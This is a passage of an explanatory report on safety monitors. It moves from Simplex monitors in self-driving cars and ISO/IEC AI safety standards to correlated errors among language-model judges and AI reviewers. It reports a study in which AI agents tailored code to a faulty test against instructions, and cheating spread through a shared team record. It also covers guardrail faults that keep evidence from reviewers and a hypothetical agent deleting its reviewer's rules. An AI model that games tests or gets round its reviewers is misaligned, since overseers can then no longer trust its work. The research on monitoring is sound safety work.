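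Terrosi and colleagues offer the result only as proof that the effect exists. They studied a single series of five versions, and even the best crashed about once every two to three kilometres. They don't give margins of error, so the smallest increase could be due to chance. With the monitor, version 5 was still safer than version 1. How often the effect would occur in a mature car is unknown. Bansal and colleagues' 2026 simulations don't help answer this, because they replay the same recorded driving errors for every design they compare.

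The finding is consistent with the Simplex proof, which guarantees that a verified monitor stops the car if the obstacle is tall enough and the car slow enough, however the network has changed. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor had no such guarantee, and its coverage never exceeded 76%. A developer who relies on measured coverage has to test the network and the monitor together after every change to the network. Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge that this is much more work than testing them separately.

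### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

A guaranteed monitor may intervene so often that the car is hardly usable. Perception Simplex can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it may make an emergency stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex is designed to reduce such stops by letting the monitor and the learned function exchange information.

The monitor can send the obstacle's location to the network's planner, which then proposes a new action. If this action passes the same safety check, the car carries it out; otherwise the backup applies the brakes. The proof still holds because no action bypasses the check. However, the proof assumes that the planner recalculates instantly, so a real car needs a safety margin for the distance it travels while the planner works. In a simulator that allowed this exchange, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs in which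 the network had missed an obstacle in the car's lane.

Passing information from the network to the monitor is riskier. The monitor uses lane positions from the network. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. Designers normally keep such unverified outputs out of a safety monitor, but Bansal and colleagues allow them under an independence condition. The monitor may use a learned function if, in a diagram of how information flows between the car's functions, no path leads from that function to the obstacle detector or from the detector to the function. They exclude functions upstream of the detector because an error there could reach both the detector and its monitor.

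They prove that when the condition holds, the car remains protected if obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. The risk if both fail depends on three probabilities:

- f₁, that the lane error by itself makes the car act dangerously;
- f₂, that the obstacle error does so if no monitor stops it;
- f₃, that the lane error also misleads the monitor.

The last column uses made-up values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for these probabilities:

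| Design | Probability of dangerous action when both fail | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 92% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 56% |

Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal and note that neither design guarantees safety in this case. In the example, however, the risk nearly triples. How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail together. Bansal and colleagues' independence condition doesn't restrict this, because two functions can share a source even when there is no path between them. ISO 26262 defines independence more strictly and also rules out common causes.

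The difference matters in their own test car, where lane and obstacle detection use the same sensors and belong to one end-to-end network. Such networks usually compute several outputs from shared early layers. An error in those layers could both hide an obstacle and distort the lane lines that the monitor relies on. The error would then reach the monitor indirectly, which the rule against upstream functions is meant to prevent.

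Bansal and colleagues defend the design by comparing lane detection to the brakes. A car that can't detect its lane correctly is in danger with or without a monitor, they argue, so every design has to assume that lane detection works. This is a good argument when the car is drifting into oncoming traffic, but a weaker one when it is driving straight towards a stationary lorry that the lane detector places in the next lane. In the second case, Perception Simplex would brake, but Synergistic Simplex would only release the accelerator.

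In their simulation, the car passed an obstacle near its lane in seven of ten runs, compared with one of ten with Perception Simplex and all ten without a monitor. Because they assumed that lane detection was always correct, the experiment measures the benefit of the trade-off but not the loss of safety.

### What the standards say about AI

The most detailed guidance is in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that ISO/IEC published in January 2024. It also exists in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It describes three architectures, which developers can combine:

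- a backup without AI, to which a monitor switches when it detects a problem;
- a supervision function that keeps the AI's outputs within safe limits;
- several AI components whose outputs go to a voter.

TR 5469 allows the monitor to use AI, but the developer then has to consider how independent it is from the main system. To reduce shared systematic failures, TR 5469 suggests varying the development team, training data, labelling rules, problem formulation, sensors, hardware and AI technology. This list goes well beyond the separate programming teams of N-version programming, but TR 5469 does not estimate how much each measure helps.

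Two passages are too optimistic. One describes independently trained models as unlikely to make errors on the same test cases, an assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment refuted for human programmers. The other instructs developers to demonstrate through simulation that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, which no number of passed tests can show.

TR 5469 also includes an example of a classification scheme. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report appeared. A second scale describes how the AI is used:

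| Usage level | Role of the AI |
| --- | --- |
| A1, A2 | Part of the safety-related system, with or without automated decisions |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development, with or without automated decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Kept separate enough to have no effect on the safety function |

A learned monitor that applies the brakes would be at level A1. If a conventional monitor performs the whole safety function, the network it monitors would probably be at level C, since one of the report's examples of that level is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Terrosi and colleagues' results suggest that assessors should also ask how the network changes the kinds of situations the monitor has to handle.

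TR 5469 contains guidance rather than requirements. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is drafting its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, according to BSI, the British standards body. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as a set of requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 3 will contain examples. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

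Edition 3 of IEC 61508 relies on this unfinished series. The draft scope of Part 1 on BSI's website applies the standard to Class I software directly and to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It mentions Class III software only in a note that lets developers use SILs for the hardware that runs it. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the catalogue entry for Part 1, lists a clarification about AI among the main changes and mentions references to external guidance. Voting on Parts 1 and 2 closed on 13 November 2026. If TS 22440 appears after the new edition, developers of Class II systems will have to wait for some of the requirements that the edition refers to.

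ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It covers "output insufficiencies" as well as faults, so it applies to a network that misses a pedestrian even though nothing has broken. Part of clause 10 of an August 2024 draft gives examples of architectural measures. According to ISO's project record, the specification's status changed to "to be revised" in February 2026. ISO has since registered a vocabulary volume, ISO 8800-1, as part of a planned series of standards on the subject.

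### A simple monitor or a learned one

Developers have to weigh the harm a monitor prevents against the useful operation it interrupts. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for this. Safety gain compares the monitored system with the unmonitored one and can be negative. Residual hazard compares the monitored system with an ideal one, and availability cost measures how much useful operation the monitor prevents.

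Simple monitors tend to greatly reduce a system's availability. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, the monitor raised a false alert in 0.4% to 1% of the steps in which the car was safe. At ten steps per second, this averages one false alert every 10 to 25 seconds, although the alerts probably came in clusters. A car that braked each time would be unpleasant to ride in, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. TR 5469 also warns that simple limits on a network's output can be so restrictive that the network behaves like the limiter, leaving little point in using one.

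A learned monitor can use more of the scene, so it may intervene less often. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes one that receives the same inputs as the network it guards and predicts how risky the network's output is. This may work well for errors that follow a recognisable pattern. But a washed-out image reaches both the monitor and the network, and similar training data may leave both with the same gaps.

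Overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between a learned monitor and a LiDAR rule. Suppose the learned monitor detects 99% of all pedestrians and the LiDAR rule only 90%. Of 1,000 pedestrians that the main network misses, the learned monitor might also miss 500, and the LiDAR rule only 150. Developers therefore need to compare monitors on the main network's errors, and repeat the comparison whenever they retrain the network.

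The choice also depends on the learned monitor's authority. If it can only add interventions to those of a simple monitor, an error it shares with the main network leaves the car with only the simple monitor's protection in that scene. If it can cancel the simple monitor's interventions, the same error can remove that protection too. Synergistic Simplex takes this risk when it lets lane detection replace an emergency stop with releasing the accelerator. It is safer to avoid needless stops by sending the obstacle's position to the planner and checking the planner's new proposal, provided that the planner responds in time.

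All of this works only if engineers can describe the danger in a simple rule, such as a minimum distance to an obstacle. They can't write such a rule for many of the tasks people now give to language models, so a second learned model may be the only practical checker for those tasks.

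## Whether AI models that check each other make the same errors

Developers already use language models to grade other models' answers, filter training data and monitor deployed systems. The checking model is mainly useful when it disagrees, because people then know where to look. If both models accept the same false claim, there is no alarm. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call this false agreement in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. It is like the factory motor's controller and monitor failing together.

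### The false-agreement formula

Take a set of false claims. Let p₁ be the fraction that the first model accepts as true, p₂ the fraction that the second accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. The fraction that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the probability that both models fail if their failures are independent. The second is the covariance of the two models' errors, the same correction that Littlewood and Miller made for separately written programs. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two models, but ρ must be measured before the formula can be used to predict how often both will fail.

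Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. The square root is then about 0.065, which gives these results:

| Error correlation | Both accept the false claim | Second model's errors that the first exposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

In this example, a correlation of 0.3 makes false agreement five times as common as it would be if the errors were independent. The correlation can't reach 1 because the first model makes twice as many errors as the second. At 0.69, the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, so comparing the two never reveals the second model's errors.

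### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used published answers from two leaderboards, the first with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and the second with 71 models and about 14,000 questions. Pairs of models chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% for random choices, and 60% of the time on the second, compared with a third for random choices. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, did so 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

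Random choice is a weak baseline. Exam writers include tempting wrong options, so two students who had never met would probably also pick the same wrong option more often than chance. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues report that pairs shared a wrong answer on 9% of all questions on the smaller leaderboard and 18% on the larger.

Models made the same errors more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also made the same errors more often, even when they had different developers and architectures. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company was associated with an increase of about 2 percentage points in matching errors, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with an increase of more than 5 points.

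Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are right, so raw agreement makes them look more alike than they are. The measure works in three steps:

1. Calculate how often the two models agree, using the probability that each gives to every option. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.
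2. Calculate how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree.
3. Divide the agreement beyond that level by the most that was possible beyond it.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, they would agree on about 65% of the questions (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity score is about 0.28, which is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653). A score of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree.

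Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both sets of questions, the more accurate models were more similar. The researchers have no firm explanation for this. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main reason. The trend was stronger among models that had received extra training to follow instructions, and switching architectures didn't seem to be enough to avoid it. Shared training data is an obvious possible cause, but to test any cause properly, researchers would have to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

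Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key, and found that each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others and saw how this can happen. If a weaker model makes the same mistake as the judge, the judge marks the mistake as correct.

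### The effective number of judges

Developers who distrust a single judge often use a panel and take the majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

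The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. To convert this into an effective number of judges, suppose that every judge's error has the same variance σ² and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The average of n judges' errors then has a variance of σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n. The average of m unrelated judges' errors would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n/(1 + (n−1)ρ)

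For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, the effective number of independent judges, m, is about 2.2. Five judges already give an m of about 2.0, and adding more similar judges can't raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli calculates that the majority would have been right on about 94% if the judges had made their errors independently. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 pairs, and 29 of these answers (9%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

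Repeated answers from a single model can be even weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed a course exercise in which students asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graduate-level science questions, repeating each question 50 times. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

Kohli also tried to recover the missing accuracy by weighting the votes. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though this method used the correct answers to set the weights. A standard statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone lowered the score to 70.7%. Across four test sets, neither method recovered more than 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap,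 recovered 21% on one set but did worse than simple voting on another. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

The best single judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel. On the other three test sets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. However, a developer would need correct answers to know which judge is best.

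Two later experiments with larger panels found similar effective numbers but do not fully support Kohli's pessimism. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models check whether a product's description supported a stated property, such as its colour. Each model used three different prompts, which made 21 judges. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models the same kinds of sentence task that Kohli had used.

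| | Kohli | Scarinci and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges | 9 | 21 (7 models, 3 prompts each) | 32 |
| Effective number | 2.0–2.5 | 2.6 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Share of the panel | 22–28% | 12% | 6–7% |

Scarinci and colleagues' panel matched the expert-checked labels 95.0% of the time, and none of the 21 judges did better alone. This is consistent with the formula, which measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not whether the panel beats its best member. An equal vote gives too little weight to a judge that is much better than the rest, but when the judges are about equally good, even two and a half effective votes can correct some individual errors.

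Scarinci and colleagues also established the correct labels in a way that favoured the panel. A computer had generated each product description along with a label. When the panel's majority agreed with that label, as it did in 89% of cases, the researchers accepted it without human review. In those cases the panel was automatically counted as right, and any judge that had voted against the majority was counted as wrong. An expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels overturned 12, or 3%. The error is therefore small, but it could matter if the best judge scored close to the panel.

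Li and colleagues show that the effective number of judges also depends on what is measured. Their figure of about two comes from scoring each answer as right or wrong. They also measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, for example 60 people choosing one answer, 30 another and 10 the third. By that measure, the 32 judges were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to at most 4.0. A third measure, of how varied the judges' deviations from human opinion were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. The right-or-wrong figure is the most relevant for a safety monitor that has to catch false claims.

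### Pairing models from different families

Developers often choose a checker from another company, hoping it will make different mistakes. Several groups have compared how strongly errors correlate within and between model families. For example, Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers on questions that a program could mark.

| Test | Same family | Different families |
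| --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first method | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second method | 0.42 | 0.35 |

In every row, errors are slightly less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family. In Kohli's panel, though, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93, apparently because the best judges fail on the same hard items.

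Gorbett and colleagues then measured how much the lower correlation helps. They tested 15 models from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, on five datasets that range from simple arithmetic statements to popular misconceptions and film reviews. The figures in the table come from probes, not from the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers, which they trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's internal activity. With the first type of probe, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With the second, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% between them, so using different families no longer helped. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, a much larger difference than the one between same-family and different-family pairs.

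This follows from the formula, because these probes wrongly accepted about a fifth of the false claims, so two of them would often accept the same one by coincidence. Coincidence accounted for about half of all false agreement, and lowering the correlation does not reduce that half. A less accurate checker can also cancel the benefit of diversity. If the first model accepts 10% of false claims, a checker from the same family that accepts 5%, with a correlation of 0.36, gives a false-agreement rate of 2.9%. A checker from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, gives the same rate if it accepts 8%.

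This result may not hold for much more accurate models. If each model accepts only 1% of false claims, chance alone would make both accept the same false claim 0.01% of the time, so nearly all false agreement would come from the correlation. Cutting ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would then reduce false agreement by about a quarter, from 0.37% to 0.27%. Using models from different families could therefore matter more for accurate models than it did in this experiment, provided that it really lowers the correlation.

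Using a different model seems to help more than using a different model family. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families. Scarinci and colleagues also found that three models from different families, with one prompt each, were 91.8% accurate, while one model with three prompts was 89.9% accurate.

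Models' capability may also affect how often they make the same errors more than whether they share a provider. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), seven models made trading decisions in 64 simulated market situations. The more capable two models were, the more their decisions moved together for reasons unrelated to an asset's real value. Having the same provider made no significant difference, but with only 21 pairs of models, the test could easily have missed a small effect.

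A developer can measure which judges make different mistakes instead of relying on model family. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members, all ranked in the top six, with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels still became slightly more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and their errors became 25% to 56% more varied, because the strong judges had been making many of the same errors. To find such replacements, a developer needs a set of cases with known answers.

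### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Developers mostly use AI checkers where nobody has the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to detect at least some cases where models agree on a false answer to such questions. They pair each claim with its opposite so that exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and ask each model about the two claims separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and researchers can tell this without knowing which claim is false.

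The share of pairs in which both models accept both claims is a lower bound on how often they agree on a false claim. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, and the method finds those six. It misses the other four, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip, and it looks the same as two models agreeing on the truth.

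More data of the same kind can't reveal the shared flips, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" on such a pair would make the models' error a correct answer without changing their responses. The bound is also least informative for the models that developers would most like to use. A model that has learned to answer opposite questions consistently seldom contradicts itself, so the bound falls towards zero however many errors the model shares with its checker.

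How much the method found depended on the dataset and on how the models tended to answer. Many of them tended to answer "yes" to everything, which produces many contradictions. When Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this tendency, the bound covered 30% to 78% of the false agreement in the models' direct answers. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, but the method could prove this for only 2% to 11%.

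The method also requires pairs in which exactly one claim is true. Only the dataset of simple factual statements had proper logical opposites. For the others, Gorbett and colleagues relied on how the questions were labelled, for example by treating "this review is positive" and "this review is negative" as opposites. A developer who generates opposites automatically will sometimes get a pair in which both claims are true or both are false, and the bound may then be too high.

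Using probes to read the models' internal activity, instead of relying on their answers, reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. The reduction came almost entirely from the probes' greater accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the direct answers (0.28 against 0.25). The probes also helped show which agreed claims people should check first. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims by the uncertainty of the less certain probe. Among the most uncertain 10%, 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random selection.

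### Disputed answers and shared difficulty

Most of these measurements use short questions with a fixed set of answers, and people don't always agree on the right one. Kohli's sentence pairs come from a collection chosen for studying human disagreement, and at least 80 of the 100 people agreed on only 18% of the pairs in the test. Suppose 45 people say a sentence is neutral and 40 say it is a contradiction. If all nine judges answer "contradiction", Kohli's method counts nine simultaneous errors, although the answer is reasonable. Answering "contradiction" was the most common mistake on the pairs that all nine judges got wrong.

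Disputed labels can't explain all of the shared errors, however. On the pairs where at least 80 people agreed, the effective number of judges was only 2.7. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot answers where the better one is fixed in advance, and found a correlation of 0.44. In the test with numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly having a wrong answer. Removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

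Chen's mathematics test is stronger evidence because people seldom dispute the answers. Chen gave 330 problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. Pairwise correlations, and an effective number calculated from them, can therefore make a large panel look safer than it is. All the models failed on 7.9% of programming tasks, which were marked by running the code. With only 17 joint failures in mathematics, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Errors in the answer key might also explain some of the 17.

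The correlation could also arise only because some questions are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee argued for human programmers. Kohli tested this by grouping sentence pairs with similar levels of human disagreement and shuffling each judge's errors within the groups. This kept any correlation that came from human disagreement and removed the rest. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, and Kohli concludes that difficulty explains little of the correlation.

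That conclusion is too strong, because human disagreement is a poor measure of what is difficult for a language model. A sentence with a misleading word may be easy for nearly everyone, yet all nine judges may get it wrong. Such a sentence still counts as difficult in Eckhardt and Lee's sense. Kohli's test rules out only difficulty for humans as the explanation, so difficulty for language models could still explain the shared errors.

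A shared failure puts a developer who relies on a checker at risk whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Different training data might help if all the models learned the same misconception from the same websites, but adding another model won't help if the question lacks the information needed to answer it.

### Longer tasks and models from late 2026

Many of the models in these experiments are old. The results from Kim and colleagues and from Goel and colleagues date from 2025, and Kohli's panel included GPT-4o. Few tests so far have used newer models or longer tasks, but most of them have had similar results.

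*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of whole documents instead of single claims. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song's procedure planted 150 errors in them. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so both missed 65. If they had missed errors independently, both would have missed about 54. The error correlation was about 0.31, close to the result for the short questions.

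The mixed pair found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. These figures are rough because Song matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors automatically, did not check the matches by hand, and had no raw output for the Claude reviews.

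*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared newer judges of two very different designs. TypeSafe's Jev is a "decision model", which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The other three judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, are language models that reason before they answer. All four judged essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Larger models from the same three companies also repeated those errors.

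The test counted a verdict as wrong when it differed from people's ratings, so the errors are partly a matter of taste. On most of the graded criteria, all the judges were stricter on average than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that unwritten rating habits could produce this pattern. The judges may have interpreted the criteria in a similar way to each other but differently from the raters.

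Two of the most capable models also shared most of their errors. *FinGREAT* (2026) compares how 44 models classified 483 passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate. Together they misclassified 43 different passages, and both got 27 of these wrong, so each made 35 errors, or about 7%. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three. The correlation is about 0.75, roughly twice the average in Kohli's panel. If the two models also chose the same wrong category each time, comparing their answers would have exposed only eight of each model's 35 errors.

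Ambiguous passages or wrong labels could have raised this figure. When a model is wrong on only 7% of the passages, a few of these can make up a large part of its errors, and *FinGREAT* doesn't separate them from real mistakes. It also covers only one narrow task. Still, this result would be expected if the trend that Goel and colleagues found in 2025 has continued.

For all but two passages, at least one of the 44 models gave the right answer, but it is hard to know which model to believe. Chen tried four automatic methods for choosing the best model for each question. The most successful achieved 9% of the possible gain over always using the best single model, and two did worse than that model.

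Models from the same company can differ across generations. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), several OpenAI models tried to identify the step at which an AI agent's work had gone wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra agreed with each other far more often than either did with the older GPT-5.5 or o3. A developer who treated those two newer models as independent checks would have overestimated how reliable their shared answer was. Some of the disagreement with the older models was noise, because those models often changed their answers when asked again.

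*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports one clear counterexample. It measured how far ten models' answers strayed from what each of 62 tasks required. One group of models had almost the same pattern of errors, with correlations of about 0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for task difficulty. Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, correlated with each other at just 0.12. With 62 tasks, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, but the result is still far below the 0.60 that Kohli measured between a Claude and a Gemini model, the highest of any pair in that panel. The two studies used different model versions and tasks, so a developer can't assume that a correlation measured on one task holds for another.

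## Applying the independence requirement to AI supervision of AI

An AI agent and its AI reviewer may share more than a tendency to make the same errors. Both may read the same log, run on the same computer or follow the same badly written instructions. Engineers can search for such links with dependent failure analysis, the method they use for a motor controller and its monitor.

### A coding agent and its reviewer

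The following analysis uses a hypothetical system. A company lets an AI coding agent change the software behind its customer accounts. The agent reads a request, edits the code, runs the tests and writes a summary. An AI reviewer reads the code, the test log and the summary, then either merges the change into the live software or blocks it. The safety requirement is that no change may let one customer see another's records.

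A change violates this requirement only if the agent writes a dangerous change and the reviewer approves it. An AND gate joins the two events, so the safety argument relies on their seldom occurring together. ISO's seven groups of initiators suggest what could make them coincide:

| Group | Shared | How both could fail | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Components of identical type | One base model | Neither recognises a missing permission check as a fault | Use a different model or a fixed rule for the review |
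| Systematic coupling | Training data and the company's coding rules | Both follow an outdated example that omits the check | Derive the reviewer's rules from the safety requirement |
| Shared information inputs | The test log | The log breaks off before the failed test, so both treat the tests as passed | Have the reviewer's own system rerun the tests |
| Communication | The agent's summary | The summary describes an earlier version of the code, and the reviewer relies on it | Review the code without the summary first |
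| Shared resources | One host computer | Memory runs out, the tests and the review both stop early, and the software merges the change by default | Block every change that lacks a completed review |
| Unintended interfaces | A folder that both can write to | The agent deletes the reviewer's rules while tidying up | Give the agent no write access to the rules |
| Insufficient environmental immunity | A limit on input length | A huge change exceeds what either model handles reliably | Reject or split large changes |

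ISO wrote these groups for vehicles, and the last one, which normally covers things like heat and water, fits only loosely. The deleted rules and the outdated summary are cascading failures, in which the agent's mistake causes the reviewer's. A reviewer built on a completely different model could fail the same way. A crash of the host computer is dangerous only because the software merges unreviewed changes. If the software blocked them, a crash would delay the work but violate no safety requirement.

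An error in the request would remain even if the company took every measure in the table. If somebody asks for a page on which "all users can view all orders" and means all employees, the agent may build the wrong page and the reviewer may confirm that it matches the request. A reviewer that checks the page against the safety requirement could still object.

The company should measure how often the reviewer misses the agent's own errors, just as a self-driving car's monitor should be tested on the errors its neural network makes. Testing the reviewer on errors planted by people could make it look better than it is.

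### Evidence that does not reach the reviewer

A reviewer may be good at judging evidence but never receive it. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) confirmed 18 such faults across 11 groups of software projects. The faults were in guardrails, the software checks that developers put around language models. In NeMo Guardrails, for example, a detector reported a match for a forbidden pattern, but the software never passed the match to the part that decides whether to block, so the output went through without a crash.

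In other cases, the guardrail didn't read the field that contained the evidence, or it used the wrong one of two fields that described the same action. Some guardrails checked text but not the images or live streams that the software also supported. Fourteen of the 18 faults affected a point where the software should have enforced a rule, for instance by blocking an output or pausing for human approval.

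For each case, Liao compared the version just before a repair with the repaired version, using a harmless marker that appeared only where the repair applied. This shows that the earlier version failed and the later one worked, but not that an update had broken a working guardrail. In eight cases, existing checks didn't yet cover newly supported features. The cases also don't show how common such faults are, because Liao selected ones that would reproduce reliably. A follow-up search through 300 recently closed code changes confirmed one more case and left three unresolved.

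For the coding agent, these faults matter most if the company adds a second reviewer. Two reviewers from different vendors may receive their evidence through the same software, and one missing field would then hide a dangerous change from both. After each update, the company could send a harmless marker along every path, then check that each reviewer receives it and that the software blocks the merge. Both checks are necessary because, in the NeMo case, a test that checked only whether the detector had found the pattern would have passed.

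The choice of evidence matters as well as its delivery. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that monitors reading the same record tend to be misled together, so approvals based on different sources count for more than additional approvals based on the same one.

### Failures that spread through shared work

Agents in a team often build on one another's work, so failures can spread between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents to report such a problem and forbade them to tailor their code to the test. Vaid called it cheating when agents tailored their code anyway.

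Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents cheated after the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 4% when it held only honest work. This is a cascading failure because one agent's violation leads others to commit the same one.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer decided which work to accept. It used the same model as the workers, GPT-5.6 Luna, yet approved only one of 172 cheats. A reviewer that shares a model with the workers therefore doesn't always share their errors, at least when the rule is explicit and the reviewer only has to recognise a violation. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers that saw them (34%) cheated too.

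A reviewer that approves only one cheat in 172 would still stop nearly all of them. If 7 of 100 agents cheat, about 0.04 cheats get through on average. If 34 cheat, about 0.2 do. The spread of cheating lets about five times as many through, even with the same reviewer accuracy, and a less accurate reviewer would let through many more.

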